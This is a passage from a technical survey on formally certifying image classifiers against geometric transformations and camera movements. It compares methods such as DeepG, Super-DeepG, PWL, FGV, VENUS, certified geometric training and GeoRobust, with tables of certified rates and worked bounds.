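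The search cells are the harder problem because every pixel needs its own evaluations. With three parameters, one sub-box of an MNIST picture requires about 12 billion of them. Storing the results in single precision would take 49 gigabytes, more than the 32 gigabytes on the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used. A program could process the grid in batches, but it would then need more than one pass.

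Even these numbers are too low for the same precision. The correction contains one term for each parameter,

L₁w₁/(2N) + … + L_dw_d/(2N),

where wᵢ is now the width of the sub-box in parameter i and Lᵢ the corresponding Lipschitz constant. With three parameters that contribute equally, N has to be three times as large to keep the sum below the same tolerance. That means 750 cells per parameter, or about 422 million in total.

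Contrast and brightness need not add much to this computation. Once the spatial parameters are fixed, the value αξ + β and the violation are both linear in α and in β, so the violation reaches its maximum at an end of each interval. The right end for brightness depends only on the candidate's slope, so a program would need to try only two values of contrast and one of brightness. For rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness together, this reduces 3.9 billion cells to 125,000. Super-DeepG's published formulas divide every parameter into N parts instead of using this shortcut. DeepG's adaptive search uses part of it by fixing brightness at one end.

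The number of sub-boxes grows in the same way. Halving the width of every parameter's interval doubles the number of verifier runs if there is one parameter, but multiplies it by 16 if there are four. This is a serious limitation because narrower sub-boxes are the most effective way to tighten the bounds.

The training method of Yang and colleagues avoids the multiplication, because each step covers only one small, randomly placed box, however many parameters there are. Certification afterwards still has to cover all the sub-boxes.

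### What DeepG certified in 2019

The main evidence on combined transformations still comes from the first set of experiments by Balunović and colleagues. In the table, R is rotation in degrees, T is translation in pixels, and Sc and Sh are scaling and shearing in per cent, each in both directions. B gives the change in contrast in per cent, followed by the change in brightness. "Attacked" is the share of pictures misclassified under at least one of 100 random transformations. All percentages of pictures are based on those that the network classifies correctly without any transformation.

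| Data | Transformations | Attacked (%) | Certified with intervals (%) | Certified with DeepG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | R(30) | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST | T(2, 2) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST | Sc(5), R(5), B(5, 0.01) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| MNIST | Sh(2), R(2), Sc(2), B(2, 0.001) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 72.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sc(20) | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | R(10), B(2, 0.01) | 3.6 | 0.0 | 71.4 |
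| Fashion-MNIST | Sc(3), R(3), Sh(2) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | R(10) | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | R(2), Sh(2) | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sc(1), R(1), B(1, 0.001) | 3.8 | 0.0 | 54.4 |

For the six combinations, interval bounds certify at most 3.5% of the pictures, while DeepG certifies between 34.0% and 72.0%. Both methods use the same sub-boxes and verifier, so the difference within each row comes from the pixel bounds.

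Comparing different rows is much less informative, because the ranges differ and Balunović and colleagues trained a separate network for each row, using the transformations they meant to certify. The number of parameters can also be misleading. Of the two MNIST combinations, the one with five parameters has more than twice the certified rate of the one with four, probably because its ranges are much smaller.

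Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on networks from the 2019 work with one transformation at a time, which allows a closer comparison. In the test of shearing by up to 2%, the network classified 72 of 100 untransformed CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and DeepG certified 69 of them. The table's 54.2% for rotation and shearing corresponds to 39 of 72. For scaling by up to 1%, DeepG certified 69 of 79 pictures, and the table's 54.4% for scaling combined with rotation, contrast and brightness corresponds to 43 of 79. The matching totals suggest that the networks and pictures were the same, though neither group confirms it.

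If they were, adding a rotation of up to 2 degrees to the shearing reduced the number of certified pictures by 30. The network misclassified only 4 of the 72 pictures under random transformations, so 29 were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Most of the decline may therefore come from looser bounds rather than real errors by the network. However, 100 random trials can easily miss an error, and the two experiments may have used sub-boxes of different widths.

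### Combinations in later work

Later tests of combinations are patchy. The experiments with FGV and PWL, described earlier, included a few.

Cohen and colleagues write that compositions "fall in the same mathematical framework" as single transformations, but they don't test any. Their only experiment with two parameters is the translation of MNIST digits, where they divided the range into 100 square sub-boxes. They leave this experiment out of their list of sample counts and grid sizes, so it gives little evidence of how the computation grows with the number of parameters. It is unknown whether Super-DeepG keeps its large speed advantage with three or four parameters.

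### Cameras that turn or move

The transformations so far all act on a flat picture. If a camera turns to the side, the picture also changes in perspective, so that the far edge of a traffic sign, for example, shrinks relative to the near edge. Durand and colleagues extend PWL to such changes. For a flat scene, any two views are related by a homography, a map that keeps straight lines straight and has the form

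u₀ = (a₁u + a₂v + a₃)/(c₁u + c₂v + c₃),
v₀ = (b₁u + b₂v + b₃)/(c₁u + c₂v + c₃).

Here (u, v) is the output pixel and (u₀, v₀) is its preimage. The denominator accounts for depth. Rotation, scaling, shearing and translation are the special cases in which the denominator is constant.

The coefficients depend on the camera's focal length, its change of position and angle, and the position of the plane. Durand and colleagues assume an ideal camera with no lens distortion and a scene in which nothing hides anything else as the camera moves. If the camera turns without changing its position, the formula holds even for scenes that are not flat.

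Their main example is yaw, a turn to the left or right by an angle ψ. Let f be the focal length in pixel spacings and (x_c, y_c) the point where the camera's axis meets the picture, and write U = u − x_c and V = v − y_c. The preimage is then

u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + U cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − U sin ψ),
v₀ = y_c + f · V/(f cos ψ − U sin ψ).

The viewing direction of a pixel at horizontal distance U from the axis makes an angle a with the axis, where tan a = U/f. The horizontal formula can be written more simply as u₀ = x_c + f · tan(a + ψ), so turning the camera just adds ψ to the viewing angle.

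### When the denominator reaches zero

The tangent grows without limit as a + ψ approaches 90 degrees. At that angle, the pixel's line of sight is parallel to the original picture plane and the denominator f cos ψ − U sin ψ is zero. As ψ passes through this point, the preimage goes to infinity on one side and returns from the other. For a pixel with U ≠ 0, this happens at the critical angle ψ_c = arctan(f/U).

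Durand and colleagues point out that the pixel value itself stays bounded near the critical angle, because the preimage is then outside the picture and takes its value from the padding. With black padding, the value is constant there. If the padding repeats the border pixels, the value can jump from one border's colour to the other's, and with mirror-image padding it can oscillate faster and faster. The calculation of the Lipschitz constant fails with any padding, because it multiplies the contrast by the speed of the preimage, which has no upper limit.

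Requiring that the parameter box contain no pixel's critical angle solves this problem. The denominator then stays away from zero over the whole box, so the speed is bounded and the Lipschitz correction works as before. In the experiments, every critical angle was at least 72 degrees in magnitude, and the camera turned by at most 20 degrees.

The horizontal speed is f/cos²(a + ψ) per radian. It is lowest when the pixel's line of sight is along the original axis and rises on either side, so its maximum is at one end of the range. Durand and colleagues also check the angle at which a + ψ = 0, which is harmless but unnecessary. The vertical speed is also highest at one end of the range.

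Yaw moves the whole picture, including the centre, which rotation leaves in place. If the smallest critical angle of 72 degrees applies to a 28×28 picture, its focal length is about 42 pixel spacings. A 5-degree yaw then moves the centre by about 3.7 spacings, whereas a 5-degree rotation moves even the corner pixels by only 1.7. So the Lipschitz constants are larger for yaw, and the pixel curves cross more cell borders.

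### Speed and tightness

PWL can't handle perspective, so Durand and colleagues compared it with their own program on ordinary rotations. The figures in their summary, up to 89% less time and 7% tighter bounds, come from this comparison, not from camera movements. The table gives PWL's value first and theirs second.

| Data and rotation | Search steps | Seconds per picture | Reduction in area between the bounds |
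|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5° | 124.0, 17.5 | 87.6, 7.0 | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5° | 124.0, 35.5 | 910.3, 98.7 | 1.0% |
| MNIST, 20° | 137.0, 72.5 | 90.3, 36.2 | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20° | 124.2, 90.5 | 891.0, 530.9 | 7.3% |

The 89% reduction is for CIFAR-10 at 5 degrees. The MNIST times at the same angle work out to a 92% reduction. Part of the gain comes from dividing the range before the first search step, and part from processing pixels in parallel. With the number of search steps held fixed, the new program was still 53% to 85% faster.

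Their errata of 23 April 2026 list further corrections to the PWL code, including a term missing from the Lipschitz constant for the slope of the candidate line. If the pixel value rises with slope 1 while the line falls with slope −0.9, the violation changes at a rate of 1.9, and a constant of 1 would be too small to prove that the bound is sound. It is unclear which versions of the program lacked this term. The constants that Cohen and colleagues observed with PWL's program are often larger than the pixel value alone could produce, which suggests that their version included it.

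### Tests on competition networks

Durand and colleagues then tested camera movements on networks from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. They used 100 pictures from each of three collections, including GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs. They used black padding, a tolerance of 0.01 and the verifier VENUS. The table gives the percentage of pictures certified, with any timeouts in brackets. The angles run from 0 to 5 degrees and the distances from 0 to 1 metre. Roll is a turn around the camera's axis, and pitch is a tilt up or down.

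| Movement | MNIST, 2 layers | MNIST, 4 layers | MNIST, 6 layers | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-10, deep | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61 | 63 | 48 | 69 | 73 (11) | 57 (4) | 0 |
| Pitch | 5 | 4 | 2 | 10 (1) | 5 (47) | 2 (4) | 0 |
| Yaw | 25 | 15 | 7 (3) | 7 (1) | 6 (50) | 1 (4) | 0 |
| Forward | 50 | 52 | 40 | 21 | 19 (33) | 9 (13) | 0 |
| Sideways | 73 | 74 | 62 | 83 | 85 (3) | 71 (4) | 0 |
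| Vertical | 53 | 53 | 42 | 24 | 33 (28) | 13 (18) | 0 |

For the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 runs timed out, and verification took 5,324 seconds on average. For the base CIFAR-10 network, computing the pixel bounds took 1,859 seconds, compared with 41 for verification.

Durand and colleagues say the rates for roll and sideways movement are high because these are exactly a rotation and a shear of the picture, which training often includes. But by their formulas, vertical movement is also a simple transformation, a stretch in one direction, and its rates are much lower. How far the pixels move is at least as plausible an explanation. On MNIST, the certified rate for yaw falls from 76% at 1 degree to 57% at 3, 25% at 5 and zero at 10.

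Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks are highly vulnerable to camera movements. The results do not fully support this, because certification can fail even when the network classifies every real view correctly. Each test used one set of bounds for its whole range, so VENUS may have found counterexamples among pictures that the bounds allow but no camera movement in the range produces. Durand and colleagues report no results with the range split into sub-boxes. Such results, or a search for real camera angles that cause errors, would help to distinguish weak networks from loose bounds.

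The same doubt applies to their case study, a network that detects whether a runway is visible. They trained it on 32×32 pictures from LARD, a collection of views from landing aircraft. They applied random rotations, shifts and changes of perspective to the training pictures, but did not train the network for robustness. It classified 594 of 656 test pictures correctly. Of the correctly classified pictures they tested, they certified only 16% for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of 1 degree.

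The first figure is surprisingly low. At a height of 100 metres, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts the ground in such a picture by at most 0.016 pixel spacings. Durand and colleagues do not state the height they used or how many runs timed out, so the low figure could be due to the network, the verifier or the scene setup.

All these tests vary one parameter at a time, while an aircraft on approach changes its position and all three angles together. The general formula allows for this, with six parameters for the change in the camera's position and angles and six more for its starting position and angles. But Durand and colleagues derive their Lipschitz constants only for a single parameter. With 250 search cells for each of the six changes, a uniform grid would have about 244 trillion cells per pixel, so certifying a realistic range of camera movements will need a search that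 avoids most of them.

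## From pixel bounds to a certificate for the network

Once the pixel bounds are sound, whether a verifier can certify the network depends on how the verifier uses those bounds, how precise it is, and how the network was trained.

### One κ for all the pixels

Suppose a picture has two pixels with values κ and 1 − κ, where κ is a transformation parameter between 0 and 1. Linear bounds can match both pixels exactly. If the network adds the pixels, a verifier with linear bounds gets κ + (1 − κ) = 1. A verifier with interval bounds treats each pixel as any value between 0 and 1, so it can only bound the sum by [0, 2].

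Suppose the correct class outscores its only rival by the sum minus 0.5. The linear bounds prove without splitting that this margin is always 0.5, while the intervals only prove that it is at least −0.5, which leaves the picture undecided. If we split the box into n equal sub-boxes, the intervals bound the sum by [1 − 1/n, 1 + 1/n] on each, so three sub-boxes are enough to prove that the margin is positive. If the true margin were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the interval proof would need more than 100 sub-boxes.

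The same cancellation works for any number of pixels. Suppose the verifier has reduced the margin to a weighted sum of pixels, Σ cᵢpᵢ + d. Substituting the pixels' linear bounds gives a single linear function a·κ + e, which is lowest at a corner of the parameter box. If κ₀ is the centre of the box and hₘ its width in parameter m, the minimum is

a·κ₀ + e − ½ · Σ |aₘ|hₘ.

The verifier must continue the substitution back to κ. If it stopped at the pixels and inserted each one's extreme value, it would lose the relationships between pixels, even if it had computed those extremes from linear bounds.

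To bound the network's output by a weighted sum of pixels, the verifier must first bound the outputs of the network's units, most of which compute max(0, s) from an input s. If it can prove that s is never negative, the unit passes its input on unchanged and adds no error. If s can have either sign, linear bounds can't match the unit exactly because its graph bends at s = 0. Tight pixel bounds therefore also help by letting the verifier determine the sign of more units' inputs. For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 0.5) from the two pixels. Under the linear bounds, its input is always 0.5, so its output is exactly 0.5. Under the intervals, its input lies in [−0.5, 1.5] and its output in [0, 1.5].

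Some of the cancellation remains even when the sign of a unit's input is undetermined. For example, two units that compute max(0, p₁ − p₂) and max(0, p₂ − p₁) have inputs 2κ − 1 and 1 − 2κ, which both range from −1 to 1. DeepPoly's upper bound for a unit with input s is (s + 1)/2, which gives κ for the first output and 1 − κ for the second. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which is the true maximum, whereas interval bounds give 2.

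### How the programs pass the bounds on

In Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues add a layer in front of the classifier that turns κ into a transformed picture, and they use the linear pixel bounds as that layer's bounds. For a rotation, the extended network has a single input, the angle, instead of 784 or 3,072 pixel values. The auto_LiRPA library then carries these bounds through the classifier, so the user only has to add the layer and give an interval for the angle.

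The library then runs either CROWN or CROWN-IBP. CROWN finds the range of every unit by substituting back to the input. CROWN-IBP uses interval arithmetic for the ranges inside the network and substitutes back only from the class scores. This is faster but less precise. FGV uses the same library, but with interval bounds, which have no slope in κ that could cancel.

VENUS, the verifier PWL uses, treats κ, the pixel values and the outputs of all units as unknowns in one optimisation problem, without substitution. Batten and colleagues use it to minimise the correct class's margin over each other class in turn. Each piece of a pixel's bound becomes one linear inequality between that pixel and κ. The same κ appears in all of these inequalities, so the problem keeps as much of the dependence between pixels as the bounds capture.

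The units need the whole-number variables. In the usual encoding, a unit y = max(0, s) whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0 gets a switch z that is either 0 or 1, along with the inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·z, y ≤ s − l·(1 − z).

The constraints force y to be 0 when z = 0 and to equal s when z = 1. This leaves no gap at the kink, so VENUS is more precise than DeepPoly or CROWN. But n undecided switches have 2ⁿ possible settings, so a run can take many minutes even though the solver can rule out most of them in groups.

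For pixel (5, 1) of the handwritten digit, the upper candidate 1.02 − 0.25φ exceeds 1 at angles below 0.08, and the correction can only raise it. The pixel-range constraint that Batten and colleagues add caps the bound at 1, acting as a second, horizontal piece, so even the bounds they call linear are slightly tighter than DeepG's.

### The bounds' share and the verifier's share

Balunović and colleagues first tested two pairings of bounds and verifier on CIFAR-10 under rotation by up to 2 degrees combined with shearing by up to 2%. Batten and colleagues then tested another two on the same transformation, which makes it a useful test case.

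| Pixel bounds | Network verifier | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | DeepPoly | 0.0% |
| Linear | DeepPoly | 54.2% |
| Linear, with the pixel range | VENUS | 65.0% |
| Two pieces, with the pixel range | VENUS | 66.0% |

Replacing intervals with linear bounds adds 54.2 percentage points. Changing the verifier and adding the pixel range together add 10.8, and the second piece adds 1.0. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that much of their gain over DeepG comes from the verifier. However, the gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Nobody has reported results for VENUS with interval bounds on this test, and it might have certified some pictures that DeepPoly could not.

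The step from 54.2% to 65.0% is also uncertain, because the two rates seem to have different denominators. DeepG's rate corresponds to 39 of 72 correctly classified pictures. Batten and colleagues report 65.0% and 66.0%, which fit a set of 100 pictures; the nearest possible rates for 72 pictures are 65.3% and 66.7%. If they counted all 100 test pictures, the matching figure for DeepG is 39%, which Yang and colleagues list, and the verifier's share grows to 26 points. If they used 100 correctly classified pictures, the two groups tested different sets. In both cases, the second piece adds about one percentage point.

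### What training changes

Balunović and colleagues trained the same small MNIST network in six ways and tried to certify each version for shifts of up to 2 pixels in both directions. Augmentation shifts each training picture at random by up to 4 pixels. PGD adds noise chosen to mislead the network, and DiffAI trains the network on proven bounds for whole regions of noisy pictures. "Attacked" again means that at least one of 100 random shifts caused an error.

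| Training | Accuracy (%) | Attacked (%) | Certified with intervals (%) | Certified with DeepG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Augmentation | 99.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| PGD | 98.9 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| DiffAI | 98.4 | 51.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 66.0 |

With the same pixel bounds, verifier and architecture, DeepG's certified rate ranges from 12.0% to 77.0% across networks. Their accuracy on unshifted digits varies by barely one percentage point, so it is almost no help in predicting which network is certifiable.

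Augmentation and PGD seem to help in different ways. Augmentation makes the network more robust to shifts, cutting successful attacks from 52% to 4%, but leaves 49.5% of the digits neither successfully attacked nor certified. Adding PGD reduces this undecided share to 22% while lowering successful attacks by only three points, so its main effect here is to make robust pictures easier to verify. Balunović and colleagues chose PGD and DiffAI because an enclosure of transformed pictures can be viewed as noise in the pixel values, and a network that is robust to noise is also robust to the enclosure's surplus pictures.

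They found the same pattern for rotations of up to 2 degrees on two much larger CIFAR-10 networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

| Network | Units | Training | Accuracy | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | PGD | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% |

DiffAI training almost removes the advantage of linear bounds, but the network trained with it classifies far fewer pictures correctly. The certified rates count only correctly classified pictures. They are 72 of 79 for ResNet-Tiny, trained with PGD, and 37 of 45 for ResNet-18, trained with DiffAI. Out of 100 test pictures, the PGD network therefore has about twice as many certificates.

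### Certified Geometric Training

DiffAI trains a network to withstand noise of equal size in every pixel, but a rotation changes some pixels far more than others. Yang and colleagues instead train with FGV's pixel intervals for small, randomly placed parts of the parameter box, a method they call Certified Geometric Training (CGT).

For the random κ of each step, CGT minimises

a · ℓ(f(κ), y) + (1 − a) · ℓ(f̂(κ − ν, κ + ν), y).

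Here y is the correct label, ℓ is the usual penalty for wrong or uncertain answers, and f(κ) denotes the scores for the picture transformed by κ. The worst-case scores f̂ combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the others, over the small interval from κ − ν to κ + ν. Over many steps, the random intervals cover the whole parameter box. The weight a starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 while ν grows from zero, so the network learns to classify before it has to become certifiable.

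Yang and colleagues choose the width ν so that a picture's widest pixel interval is about as wide as the noise in ordinary robustness training, and they reduce ν if the trained network performs poorly. For rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, raising ν increased the certified rate from 45.6% to 51.7% but lowered the accuracy on untransformed pictures from 73.5% to 69.8%. Raising it further lowered both, to 50.8% and 66.6%.

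The results for combined transformations show how much training can make up for loose bounds. Each pair of numbers gives the accuracy on untransformed pictures and the certified rate, both as percentages of all test pictures.

| Data and transformations | PGD and augmentation, with DeepG | CGT, with FGV |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3, 34.0 | 99.1, 92.6 |
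| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 99.2, 72.0 | 99.1, 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 68.5, 39.0 | 70.1, 51.0 |
| CIFAR-10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2, 43.0 | 71.3, 42.3 |

The gains are very large on MNIST and mixed on CIFAR-10. The last row slightly understates CGT's performance relative to DeepG, because CGT certifies 49% of the 100 pictures that DeepG handled and 42.3% of the full set of 10,000. Yang and colleagues conclude from results like these that training a network for certification and then using a fast, imprecise verifier works better than applying precise bounds to a network without such training.

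A certified rate therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. For shifts of MNIST digits by up to 2 pixels, FGV certified 89.8% of the pictures for a CGT network and 82.6% for a network trained on interval bounds for noise around shifted pictures. It certified none for a network trained with PGD and augmentation, although DeepG had certified 77.0% for a network trained that way.

Yang and colleagues also applied CGT to a network that predicts a steering angle from a picture of the road. This network has no classes, so the verifier bounds the predicted angle over all rotations of the picture by up to 2 degrees. The certified error in the table is the average distance from the correct angle to the farther bound.

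| Training | Average error | Certified error | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. Without CGT, the bounds are useless because they cover practically every angle the network can produce. With CGT, they are 5.43 degrees wide, and the average error is lower than with augmentation alone. The experiment used only FGV's intervals, so it doesn't show how much linear bounds would have proved about the other two networks.

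### A larger network without geometric training

Super-DeepG certified a Tiny ImageNet network on 18 of 100 pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way. The network comes from the 2024 verification competition, and its developers had not trained it for geometric robustness.

Super-DeepG certified 48% of these pictures for shearing, so the network must classify at least 48 of them correctly when they are not rotated. At least 30 correctly classified pictures therefore have no certificate for rotation. Cohen and colleagues do not report an attack, so it is unclear how many of these the network would misclassify at some angle.

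Yang and colleagues trained two Tiny ImageNet networks with CGT for the same rotations. The smaller one classified 26.0% of the unrotated pictures correctly, and FGV certified 13.1%. For the larger one, a wide residual network, the figures were 32.2% and 17.4%. Precise bounds on a more accurate network seem to certify about the same share of pictures as loose bounds on a specially trained one. But the 18% rate comes from 100 pictures, so its sampling error is about 8 points either way, and the networks also differ in ways other than training.

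### Searching for the worst transformation directly

A geometric transformation has only a few parameters, even when the network has hundreds of thousands of units, so one could skip the pixel bounds and study the margin directly as a function m(κ) of those parameters. To evaluate m(κ), a program transforms the picture, runs the network, and subtracts the highest rival score from the correct class's score. The picture is robust if m stays positive over the whole parameter box.

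In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) search for the minimum of m with a program called GeoRobust. It evaluates m at the centre of the box, cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides, and evaluates m at the new centres. Then it cuts the most promising cells again, favouring large cells and those with a low value at the centre. This strategy comes from DIRECT, an optimisation method published in 1993 that needs no Lipschitz constant. GeoRobust cuts more cells per round than DIRECT because a graphics processor can evaluate many pictures almost as fast as one.

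The method needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle very large networks of any design. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet50, it averaged 2.4 seconds per picture with one parameter and 4.5 seconds with four. Wang and colleagues also used it to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers under combined rotation, scaling and translation.

The theorem behind GeoRobust concerns convergence. If m has the Lipschitz constant K on the parameter box, rescaled so that every side has length 1, then after T rounds the lowest value found exceeds the true minimum by less than

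K · (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where n is the number of parameters. GeoRobust therefore finds the worst transformation eventually. But it does not compute a proven value for K, so when it stops, the formula gives no number for the remaining error. With four parameters, halving the error limit also takes about 16 times as many rounds.

GeoRobust instead uses an estimate to decide whether a picture is robust. It multiplies the steepest slope between points it has evaluated by the distance from the centre of the best cell to its corners, then subtracts the product from the lowest value found. If the result is positive, Wang and colleagues count the picture as verified. The slope between two points can be smaller than K but never larger, so the estimate can be too optimistic.

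Suppose m equals 1 at κ = 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The sampled slopes are then all zero, so the estimated minimum is 1. But m could still fall to −1 at κ = 0.4. Wang and colleagues state that the estimate is a valid lower bound once the search has located the cell containing the minimum, but it fails here even though 0.4 lies in the middle cell, which ties for best. DeepG avoids this problem in its search for the largest violation because it derives its gradient bounds from the interpolation formula rather than from sampled slopes.

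The estimates look good in practice. On CIFAR-10, GeoRobust's verified rate matched that of a fine grid search, at 74.8% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 66.4% for up to 30. For ResNet50 under rotation, scaling and translation together, both methods gave 46%, while random sampling missed some errors and gave 49%. However, matching a grid search does not rule out errors between the grid points.

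At NeurIPS 2025, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio presented another search of this kind, based on Hölder optimisation. A Hölder condition generalises the Lipschitz condition to

|m(κ) − m(κ′)| ≤ H · |κ − κ′|^r, with r between 0 and 1,

and r = 1 is the Lipschitz case. Cohen and colleagues set aside "unsound methods" in their survey of alternatives, apparently with this work in mind. Hölder optimisation is not unsound in itself. For one parameter, if H is a proven constant, a single evaluation at the centre c of a cell of width h guarantees that m is at least m(c) − H·(h/2)^r throughout the cell, and a search that covers the box with such cells is a proof. If the program estimates H from the values it has seen, the result has the same weakness as GeoRobust's.

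A proven Lipschitz constant for a whole network is usually large, but it might still be usable with one parameter. Suppose m is at least 2 at every centre and has a proven Lipschitz constant of 10,000 per radian. Cells slightly narrower than 0.0004 radians are then enough, and about 2,600 of them cover a range of 60 degrees. Four such parameters would require about 47 trillion cells.

Even without a proven constant, a search can show that the network is not robust. If GeoRobust finds a κ with a negative margin, the network misclassifies the picture transformed by κ. A counterexample from VENUS does not guarantee that the network misclassifies a transformed picture, so a direct search could help to resolve the cases that pixel bounds leave undecided.
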